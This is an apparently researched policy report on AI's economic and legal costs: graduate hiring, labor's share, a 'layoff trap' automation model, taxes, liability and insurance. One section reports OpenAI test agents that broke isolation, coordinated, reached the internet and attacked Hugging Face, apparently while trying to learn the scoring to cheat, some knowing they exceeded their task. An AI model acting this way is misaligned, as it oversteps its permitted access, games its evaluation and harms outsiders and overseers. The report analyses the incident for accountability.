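The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ on education, health care and government, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. Some of that may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its data. But some young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may also have found similar work at a school or hospital, in which case the payroll figures overstate their loss.

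*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in graduates' unemployment, which should have risen if they were failing to find any work. The paper used the government's monthly household survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the four previous years, because graduates' unemployment is always highest in summer. Recent graduates' unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one generally added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

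These results fit the payroll data better than they seem to, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a warehouse isn't unemployed. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. The main harm so far may therefore be worse first jobs rather than unemployment, though nobody has yet followed enough individual graduates to confirm this. The household survey could also miss a moderate effect, because its sample is small once divided by age and occupation.

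Asking workers directly gives an even lower number. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a summer 2026 YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. These answers are evidence against mass dismissals, but they are little help in measuring hiring, because people can't report losing a job that an employer never advertised.

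Evidence as of late 2026 indicates that entry-level hiring in exposed occupations has declined, at least among the kinds of firms that use ADP. AI is a plausible cause of part of the decline, and the case for it has become stronger as the decline has lasted longer than other explanations can account for. AI's share of the decline is still uncertain by a factor of two or more.

### Labor's share of income

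Labor's share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Quartz (2026) reported that it was 53.7 percent in American businesses outside farming in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Output per hour was 2.8 percent higher than a year before. Hourly compensation, however, fell by 0.1 percent after inflation in the year to the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

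So business owners have been getting a larger share of what the economy produces. The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, draws the same conclusion. But the figures can't show why, because labor's share can also fall when companies raise prices faster than wages or when industries that employ few people grow faster than others.

The missing entry-level jobs are too few to account for much of the decline in labor's share. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford sample, and 57 percent of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 percent shortfall in that 57 percent comes to about 0.8 percent of all jobs. Even if beginners earned as much as everyone else and none of their lost pay went to other workers, labor's share would fall by less than half a percentage point. The first estimate of the same quarter's share was 54.1 percent, and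 an ordinary revision changed it by nearly as much.

Productivity figures change after publication too. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in a row, which raised measured productivity although the estimates of output stayed the same. Neither series is much use for measuring AI's effect on one age group.

### Why beginners bear the cost

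A firm can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 100 junior employees and 20 leave each year. If it replaces only 10 because of AI, it has 90 a year later. The firm avoids severance pay and bad publicity, and it keeps the people who know its systems. The loss falls on the 10 people it would otherwise have hired. They have no contract or union, and they probably never learn that the jobs existed.

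These beginners are the side of the market that can't easily walk away, in the sense used in the first section. Unlike a 40-year-old analyst, who can stay in their current job until hiring recovers, a new graduate needs someone to hire them now.

So far there is little sign that wages for beginners are falling, which could in principle lead firms to hire more of them. Starting pay for young workers who were hired shows no clear relation to their occupation's exposure to AI. The data cover only base salary, so they would not show smaller bonuses. The comparison is within occupations, so it also misses the pay cut someone takes by settling for a different kind of work.

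Suppose a graduate expected a $60,000 job and takes one at $40,000. The $20,000 loss falls first on the graduate, but others share it. Workers and employers together owe 15.3 percent of wages in payroll taxes, so Social Security (the federal pension program) and Medicare collect $3,060 less, and income tax revenue falls as well. Parents may provide a room or keep the graduate on their health insurance, which US law allows until age 26. If the graduate finds no work, unemployment insurance usually pays nothing because eligibility depends on past earnings, so the graduate has to rely on savings, family and programs for the poor.

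The loss of an entry-level job could also affect a worker's later career. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish between textbook knowledge and knowledge gained through practice, such as how to handle an angry client. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend more on practice. Beginners used to gain this practical knowledge by doing routine work, which is the work AI now does most easily. A firm that stops training beginners may run short of senior staff in ten years, but it can hope to recruit people its rivals trained. If most firms count on that, all of them end up paying more for experienced workers.

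Firms that automate save on wages, and competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. AI developers and chipmakers receive part of the savings as revenue. Some experienced workers also benefit. In occupations where people mostly use AI as a collaborator, employment of workers over 40 has grown slightly faster than elsewhere.

The speed of AI development probably adds to beginners' losses, because people choose a career years before they start it. A student who began a computer science degree in 2021 had no reason to expect ChatGPT and graduated into the 2025 job market. If the same technology had arrived over fifteen years, later students could have chosen other subjects, and firms would have had time to find new ways to train beginners. No study has measured how much difference that would have made.

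### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition between companies that use AI can lead them to automate so much that their owners lose money along with their workers. Their argument depends on workers also being customers.

Suppose seven identical firms each have 100 tasks and pay workers $100 per task. AI can do a task for $30, which saves $70. Adapting AI to a firm's work gets harder as the firm automates more, so fitting it to the first task costs $1, to the second $2, and so on. These amounts are the paper's illustrative values, scaled so that the wage is $100.

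When a firm automates a task, the worker loses $100 in wages and recovers $30 from a new job or benefits. The worker would have spent half of the missing $70 on products these seven firms sell, so their sales fall by $35. The loss is spread evenly, so the firm that automated loses only $5 and its rivals lose the other $30.

Each firm compares its $70 saving with its own $5 loss and keeps automating until the next task would cost more than $65 to adapt, so it stops at 65 tasks. If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the full $35 loss and stop at 35 tasks.

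| | No automation | Firms decide together | Each firm decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated, out of 100 | 0 | 35 | 65 |
| Change in each firm's profit | $0 | +$613 | +$163 |
| Workers' income per 100 tasks | $10,000 | $7,550 | $5,450 |

Both owners and workers do worse when each firm decides alone. No firm can fix this by automating less, because it would still lose sales when its rivals lay off workers, and it would give up its own savings. Foreseeing this outcome doesn't help either, since automating 65 tasks is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

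More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the whole $35 and stop automating at 35 tasks. With two firms, each would automate 52 or 53. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70, twice as many as the firms would choose if they decided together.

Cheaper AI raises both how much firms automate when each decides alone and how much they would automate if they decided together, so the gap between the two stays the same. The gap widens when AI produces more than a human worker, because each firm then hopes to take customers from the others by producing more. All the firms expand at once, so none gains market share.

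### How much depends on the assumptions

The gap depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recovered $90 of every $100 instead of $30, each automated task would cost the seven firms only $5 in sales, and the gap would shrink from 30 tasks to about 4. It would disappear if they recovered the full $100. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because most of the extra spending would go to their rivals.

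Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think incomplete recovery is more likely, citing a 1993 study that found large, lasting losses among workers displaced from long-held jobs. A 23-year-old who takes a different first job may recover more easily, so the study applies better to mass layoffs than to the hiring slowdown of 2022 to 2026.

The assumption about spending also favors the argument, because few people spend half their income on one industry's products. If displaced workers would have spent 5 percent of the lost income there, the gap would be 3 tasks. The paper argues that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, so a model of a single industry understates the problem. That is reasonable if many industries automate at once. But across a whole economy, more of the income workers lose returns as spending by shareholders and AI companies, and a central bank can cut interest rates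 when demand is weak. The basic model includes no central bank and no spending by owners on the industry's products. If owners spent half their profits there, the gap would narrow only from 30 tasks to 26.

A more basic objection is that buyers gain from lower prices. In the basic model, AI and people produce the same amount, so the firms sell as many goods after the layoffs as before, and the price falls when spending falls. In the example, each unit sells for $22.75 less than it would without automation if each firm decides alone, and $12.25 less if they decide together. Much of what the firms lose is therefore a gain to whoever buys the goods, including workers who kept their jobs. The first section distinguished this kind of effect on bystanders from smoke. The paper calls the loss a deadweight loss, meaning that nobody gains what others lose, but it adds up profits and wages in dollars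 and leaves out the buyers' gain. It acknowledges a similar limitation when it discusses more productive AI.

The model gives good reason to think that rival firms could hurt themselves by automating, but weaker reason to think that society as a whole would be poorer. One test is whether profits are falling at firms in industries with mass layoffs, as they should be if this trap were already operating on a large scale. Labor's record-low share of income suggests the opposite for the economy as a whole, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement hasn't reached the scale their test would need. They suggest looking first at customer support, where thousands of firms are automating at the same time.

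### Why the paper favors an automation tax

A universal basic income would pay everyone the same amount whether or not they had a job. In the model, it raises every firm's sales by the same amount however many tasks the firm automates, so the firm still compares $70 with $5 and automates 65 tasks. Higher profits might even attract new competitors, which would widen the gap. The payment would still give people more to live on, which may be reason enough for it. A tax on profits wouldn't reduce automation either, because a firm that keeps, say, 80 percent of its profit still does best by making that profit as large as possible.

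Retraining reduces the gap because it helps displaced workers earn and spend more. Suppose it cut each displaced worker's loss in half, from $70 to $35. Lost sales per task would fall to $17.50, of which the firm that automated would bear $2.50. That firm would then automate 67 or 68 tasks, slightly more than before. The gap would still narrow from 30 tasks to 15, because automation would do less harm and the firms would choose more of it together. Halving the loss would be a large improvement for a displaced worker. The paper's only objection is that retraining can't close the gap unless workers recover everything they lost.

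An automation tax would change the firm's decision directly. In the example, the right rate is $30 per automated task, which equals the sales the firm's rivals lose from each one. For each task, a firm would then weigh a $70 saving against $5 in lost sales and $30 in tax, and it would stop automating after 35 tasks.

Who bears the tax depends on where the money goes. Each firm would pay $1,050. If the government returned the money to the firms in equal payments, each would end up with the $613 gain in the table. If the government kept it, each firm would be $438 worse off than without any automation, so owners would prefer no tax. If the money went to displaced workers, part of it would return to the firms as sales. Customers would also pay $10.50 more per unit than when firms decide alone. The claim that both workers and owners gain therefore holds most clearly when the firms get their money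 back.

The tax would also be hard to collect. A government can count a factory's robots more easily than the tasks a law firm has given to a chatbot. Jobs a firm never created are harder still to count, especially at a new company that used AI from the start and has no old jobs to compare with. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, and warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. Faivre and Cen note that critics of earlier robot taxes raised similar problems of definition. South Korea's so-called robot tax avoided some of these problems by working through a tax credit for investment in automation, and one evaluation suggested that it could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

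### Insurance and payroll taxes

When someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, wage insurance covers part of the difference in pay, usually for a limited time. If it covered half, a worker who went from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year. In the layoff model it works like retraining, by replacing lost income. Funding it through general taxes would spread the cost widely, but a charge on payrolls would make human workers more expensive and give firms another reason to automate.

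Unemployment insurance in the United States already charges employers partly according to their layoffs, so a firm whose former workers claim more benefits later pays a higher rate. This puts some of the cost of layoffs on the firm that makes them, though the firm may recover part of it through lower wages. A higher charge would discourage layoffs, but it could also discourage hiring, since the firm might later have to lay off any new employee.

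A payroll tax cut for young hires would address the problem more directly. Employers pay a 7.65 percent payroll tax on most wages, or $3,825 a year for a $50,000 job, but no such tax on software that does the same work.

| | Who pays first | Whom it mainly helps | Effect on someone who can't find a first job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers or employers, depending on the funding | People who move to a lower-paid job | None, because there is no old wage to insure |
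| Unemployment insurance charged by layoffs | Employers that dismiss people | Workers with enough past earnings to qualify | Little help, and possibly fewer openings |
| Payroll tax cut for young hires | Other taxpayers | Employers and the extra people they hire | Better chance of a job |
| Automation tax | Firms that automate | Whoever receives the revenue | Better chance of a job if firms automate less |

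Both kinds of insurance were designed for people who lose jobs, so they would not cover most of the harm in the payroll data, which comes from firms hiring less. They would become much more useful if firms started dismissing people instead.

The payroll tax cut reaches beginners but could be expensive. Suppose employers would have hired 100 young people anyway, and the cut leads them to hire 105. The government gives up $3,825 on each of the 105, or about $402,000 a year, to create five jobs. That is about $80,000 per extra job, more than the $50,000 each job pays. Most of the money goes to employers for people they would have hired anyway. Limiting the cut to firms that increase their number of young employees would cost less, but some firms might then hire a 24-year-old instead of a 27-year-old.

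## The Hugging Face break-in and liability for safety shortcuts

Hurrying can also make AI less safe, which may harm people who have no dealings with the developer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data for other developers. The known damage was modest, and OpenAI paid for much of the investigation. But no court has made OpenAI reimburse outsiders for what they spent, and a larger accident could do more harm than any developer could pay for.

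### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents, AI models that work through a task by themselves over many steps, could break into software. Some of the test problems turned out to have no solution. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

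METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat. Some recognized that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway. The investigation covered about a week of activity and relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. It did not cover earlier warning signs during training or OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat.

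OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in partly to training, which had rewarded some cheating, and partly to agents that rarely gave up on problems they couldn't solve. The company also hadn't applied the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's instructions and controls reduced the agents' tendency to attack computer systems, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI's current monitoring software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

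In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand how serious this was, and OpenAI restarted its tests within days.

### Who paid for the cleanup

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face closed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and keys, and brought in outside specialists. Its staff worked around the clock. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help analyzing the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so the company ran an open model on its own hardware. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and data it offers to the public. It hasn't published a figure for the cost of its response.

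Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. Suppose 100,000 users each spent 15 minutes on this and their time was worth $40 an hour. Together they would have lost $1 million, or $10 each, which is too little for any one of them to sue over. American courts also rarely award damages when carelessness causes a stranger to lose only time or money, so the users will probably never be compensated.

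OpenAI spent 3 million hours of chip time on its investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported experts' estimates that this was worth $4 million to $15 million, or $1.33 to $5 an hour. Some of that chip time may have come out of the existing research budget, in which case part of the burden on OpenAI was delayed research. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also paused parts of its training for that period and added safeguards that need about 20 percent more computing in some kinds of training. These measures shouldn't all be attributed to the break-in, because OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face, and it was also preparing for a more capable model called Astra.

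METR received about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models but took no other payment from the company. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR depends on donations, so donors paid for much of the researchers' time. Taxpayers paid for the police and for California's investigators.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and complete records of what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The $100 million looks more like a negotiating position than an estimate of losses. TechSpot noted that Delangue wasn't asking for damages and that OpenAI hadn't publicly agreed to either request. OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defense and helped with the investigation.

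A lawsuit would not have been easy to win. American computer crime law lets a hacking victim recover the cost of investigating, but Hugging Face would have had to show intentional access, and OpenAI's staff said repeatedly that the agents acted in ways the company "did not intend." Hugging Face's owners may not have lost much either. *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra* (Nusca, 2026) reported that Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, up from the $4.5 billion at which investors valued it in 2023. The price might have been higher without the break-in, but there is no sign of lasting damage.

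### Was competition to blame?

California says competition was at least indirectly a cause of the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was predictable because the company's culture put growing and building new models quickly ahead of safety. OpenAI hasn't yet answered these allegations at trial. In its own account, OpenAI doesn't mention competition among the causes, and METR didn't investigate the company's management decisions.

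Some of the facts are consistent with hurry. OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the July outage, before connecting the outage with the May warning. It had monitoring software but hadn't turned it on for these tests, and monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise train models. But a company with no rivals can also fail to pass on a warning. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three cases in which its agents had broken into outside systems. That could mean that all developers face the same competitive pressure, or only the same technical problem.

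The best evidence would be internal records of who decided to restart the tests, what they knew, and what they thought they would lose by waiting longer. California's lawsuit may reveal some of those records. A finding that managers worried about falling behind another company would be much stronger evidence than the speed of the restart alone.

Seven older lawsuits, filed in November 2025, make a more specific claim. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers say the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week to get ahead of Google. A court can check this claim against OpenAI's schedule because it names a rival and a date, but nobody has proved it yet either.

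### How rivals affect spending on safety

The economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled this problem in a 2026 working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, as UChicago Harris (2026) describes it, firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

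A much simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on speed. The chance that the winner's system causes a disaster equals the fraction of its budget that the winner spent on speed. A safe win is worth $100 billion or $200 billion. A disaster costs every firm's owners the equivalent of $100 billion, whichever firm caused it. Each firm chooses the budget split that is best for itself, given what the others do.

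| Number of firms | Value of a safe win | Share spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Average result for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 billion | 20% | +$20 billion |
| 5 | $100 billion | 29% | –$14 billion |
| 2 | $200 billion | 25% | +$50 billion |
| 5 | $200 billion | 35% | –$9 billion |

More rivals and a bigger prize both increase the danger. With five firms, each expects to lose money and would be better off if nobody raced. Each stays in the race because a firm that quit would still suffer from a disaster caused by the others. If one of the five firms in the second row left, the other four would spend 27 percent on speed, and the firm that left would expect to lose $27 billion instead of $14 billion. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same result in their model, and it may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on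 it.

In this example, speed only helps a firm beat its rivals, so the firms would do best to agree to spend nothing on it. In reality, earlier AI could also bring earlier medicines, so some delay would be a loss. The example also counts only the losses a disaster causes the firms' owners. Other people's losses don't affect the firms' choices unless a court or a law makes the firms pay for them.

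Using an earlier model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman also found that more competitors increase the danger. In their model, the danger grows when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has reason to take more risk. So publishing every developer's progress could make a race worse, even though publishing safety incidents helps regulators.

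Some policies in the Bueno de Mesquita model work in unexpected ways:

- A firm that can convincingly commit to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be believable, which is hard when nobody outside the firm can check it.
- Limiting firms' computing power can backfire, especially when there are few of them. With more resources, they may spend more on safety as well as on speed.
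- A government project that puts safety first can make private firms more cautious.
- Reducing the number of firms helps, particularly if those that remain get more resources.

The last idea has drawbacks that a model of safety can easily leave out, since fewer developers could charge higher prices and would have more political influence. Still, the model gives a good reason to take developers seriously when they ask for rules that apply to everyone. After the break-in, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for ways to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. A developer that wants to be more careful without falling behind its competitors would ask for this, but so would one that wants to slow them down.

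### Why a developer might be careful anyway

Developers arguably have enough reason to be careful already. A business won't give an agent access to its files if it expects the agent to attack other companies. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the break-in to affect their price. Without a court order, OpenAI published a long technical report, let METR's researchers read more than a thousand transcripts, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

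The break-in also delayed OpenAI's research, so taking shortcuts on safety ended up slowing the company down. If developers expect such delays, the trade-off between speed and safety is weaker than in the model.

However, the safeguards were strongest where customers would have noticed a failure. OpenAI used them in ChatGPT but not in its internal tests, and it reported that the break-in didn't affect its own customers' data or service. The victims were outsiders, so they couldn't respond by cancelling a subscription. Testing the worst a model can do requires removing some restrictions, which justifies part of the gap. But monitoring doesn't stop an agent from showing what it can do, so this doesn't explain the missing alerts.

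Reputational damage also takes time to affect a company. OpenAI released Astra, its next major model, in early September, about six weeks after it admitted responsibility for the break-in. Any commercial penalty was too small to prevent the release.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state mainly claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by running unsafe tests and misleading people about its safeguards, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers the whole community. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment had flaws. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

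OpenAI responded that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its published reports and new safeguards, and said it had cooperated with the state. In its complaint, California disputes that OpenAI cooperated and accuses it of answering subpoenas mostly with public information.

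Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, someone who develops or uses AI can't escape liability for harm by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that it took reasonable care, or that nobody could have foreseen this attack.

In its complaint, California objects that the public has to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. But most of the remedies it seeks would not repay anyone. It asks the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up profits from risky conduct, and impose civil penalties, which would go to public funds.

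The size of the penalties would also depend on what the court counts as a violation. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum for 80 incidents would be $200,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each of, say, ten million Californians who relied on OpenAI's promises, the maximum would be $25 billion. Judges have wide discretion, and a penalty that large is very unlikely.

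The nuisance claim could shift more of the cost to OpenAI. In an earlier California case, paint companies agreed to pay $305 million toward removing lead paint from homes. A court could order OpenAI to pay for better defenses at organizations its agents might attack. But courts in other states have rejected attempts to expand nuisance law, and OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the condition the state complains about.

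### When the harm is bigger than the company

Suppose a developer's system has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, for an expected harm of $1 billion. If the developer has only $20 billion, a court can't collect more than that, so the developer expects to pay 1 percent of it, or $0.2 billion. A $0.5 billion safeguard that removes the risk would save society $0.5 billion on balance, but the developer would lose $0.3 billion by installing it.

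This is the judgment-proof problem, which the legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed in 1986. It weakens liability where a race is most dangerous. In the earlier example with five firms and a $100 billion prize, the chance of disaster was 29 percent. If the firm that caused the disaster also owed $100 billion in damages and could pay in full, the chance would fall to 17 percent. If it could pay only $20 billion, the chance would be 25 percent.

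The largest developers have stock market values well above $20 billion, but they too might be unable to pay for a disaster they caused. Much of that value is expected future profit, which a disaster could wipe out before the victims reached court. Lenders with a claim on the company's data centers might also collect first. And if the disaster did $1 trillion in damage, even the largest developers would probably fall short.

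Other people hold the $80 billion that the developer can't pay. The division below is invented, apart from the developer's share.

| Who loses | If the disaster happens | Expected loss at a 1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $20 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Victims' own insurers | $25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Governments, through relief and medical care | $15 billion | $0.15 billion |
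| Victims | $40 billion | $0.40 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $1.00 billion |

The insurers and governments would recover some of their losses later through higher premiums and taxes. An insurer that has paid a victim can usually also claim against whoever caused the harm, so insurers and victims could end up competing for the same $20 billion.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making developers pay for large risks when smaller accidents reveal them. Suppose a small accident that shows the same carelessness has a 20 percent chance of happening. Punitive damages of $4 billion for that accident would add an expected $0.8 billion to the developer's costs, which is the amount missing in the first example. A company with $20 billion could pay the $4 billion. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of near miss Weil means. But American courts usually reserve punitive damages for reckless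 or malicious conduct, and rarely let them exceed nine times the actual loss. For a $10 million loss, that limit would be $90 million. Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened, whereas in the Anthropic settlement the law set a range of damages for each book.

### Insurance

A developer with $20 billion has little reason to buy $100 billion of insurance. If the risk of a $100 billion loss is 1 percent a year, the premium would be at least $1 billion a year, but the insurance would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only $0.2 billion. The rest of the benefit would go to victims. This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory, as nearly all American states do for drivers.

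If an insurer had to cover the full $100 billion, it would want to know how the developer tests its models. It could charge developers with good monitoring less, or refuse to cover those with none. The developer would pay the premium and might pass part of it on to customers, who would then pay for more of the risk in the products they use.

Insurers willing to offer that much cover are hard to find. They can handle many separate accidents, because most customers pay premiums in a year when a few make claims. But a single flaw in a widely used AI model could cause thousands of claims at once. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover 0.3 percent of the harm in the example.

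Some insurers have been trying to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI rather than those that develop it. If a customer sues a business over something its chatbot did, and its policy excludes AI, the business has to pay the claim itself or try to recover the money from the developer.

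Nuclear power offers one model for compulsory insurance. Each American nuclear site must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives every owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A similar fund for AI could give rival developers a reason to monitor each other's safety. But nuclear owners owe nothing beyond the $16 billion, so the public still bears the risk of the largest accidents. In the $100 billion example, a fund that size would leave others to bear $84 billion.

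### Negligence and strict liability

In most American accident cases, a victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care. Courts often look at what other companies in the same business do, so if every developer skips the same precaution to keep up, a victim may struggle to show that one of them was unreasonable. Judges can find a whole industry careless, but they don't do so often. OpenAI's reply that every major laboratory has the same problem would therefore help its defense somewhat in a negligence case.

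Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. Its liability doesn't depend on what other developers do, and a victim doesn't need to use the developer's records to reconstruct its safety decisions. The developer has reason to adopt any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones a court would never think of.

There are good arguments against strict liability. A strictly liable developer might withhold useful products, or move risky work into a small company with few assets. Victims can also prevent some harm themselves. The agents used Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had left exposed on the internet, and a rule that always put the whole loss on OpenAI would give users less reason to protect theirs. Courts can reduce the award when a victim was careless, but they can't do much about a company with no money,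 so strict liability works best with compulsory insurance.

Florida is already testing strict liability against OpenAI. Its June 2026 lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT users also claims negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state wants damages and penalties, and it has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Making executives liable slightly increases the money available to victims. It could affect decisions more, because the company's bankruptcy wouldn't erase an executive's personal debt.

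### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one.

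The directive would have done little for the victims of the Hugging Face break-in. It compensates people rather than companies, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. The main model behind the attack was an internal model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so it may not count as a product on the market. The directive would be much more useful to someone hurt by a chatbot or an AI system in a car.

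It also doesn't require developers to carry insurance. If a company is bankrupt, a country may compensate victims through a special fund, preferably without using taxpayers' money. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### State laws and attempts to override them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a quarter of the lowest estimate for the cost of the chip time OpenAI used to investigate the break-in. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law pays victims or lets them sue under it. The laws are useful to victims mainly because the reports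 may later help prove a case.

In 2025 some members of Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A presidential order can't repeal a state law by itself, but it can make states less willing to pass new ones.

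Supporters of a national rule argue that complying with fifty sets of requirements would be expensive, especially for small developers. That is a fair objection to fifty reporting systems, but it applies less to liability, since other manufacturers already deal with fifty states' accident law. A federal law that canceled only statutes written for AI would leave California's current lawsuit largely intact, because the suit relies on much older law on unfair competition and public nuisance. If the federal law also barred ordinary accident claims without replacing them, the people harmed would bear more of the cost.

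### Suing before a disaster happens

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

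An order to stop would avoid the judgment-proof problem because it would come before the harm and wouldn't depend on the companies' ability to pay. Suing all five together also addresses the objection that a company that stops alone will only fall behind, although it does nothing about developers in other countries.

Unlike California's attorney general, the nonprofits can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have already lost money or property because of the practice they object to. This requirement has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. A charity that has spent money responding to AI risks may try to count that as a loss. Most of the people the suit is meant to protect haven't lost anything yet.

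## Taxes on AI and who would bear them

Unlike a lawsuit, a tax doesn't require a victim who can prove a loss, and it can raise money before anything goes wrong. But a company that owes a tax may charge its customers more, pay less for land, or build somewhere else. In July 2026, Virginia began taxing the electricity that data centers use. It still exempts most of the equipment inside them from sales tax, which saves the industry about three times what the new tax costs it.

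### Virginia's sales tax exemption

Data center operators and their tenants pay no Virginia sales tax on servers, cooling equipment or backup generators if the operator has promised the state a minimum investment and number of jobs. In the year to June 2025 they reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases, which saved them $1.94 billion, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The exemption is due to expire in 2035.

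In November 2026 the Virginia legislature's audit commission estimated that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers had saved companies an average of $811.5 million a year from 2021 to 2025. The business that the exemption attracted brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar the companies saved (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). The commission also credited every $1 million of exempted tax with 29 jobs (Scott, *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years*, 2026).

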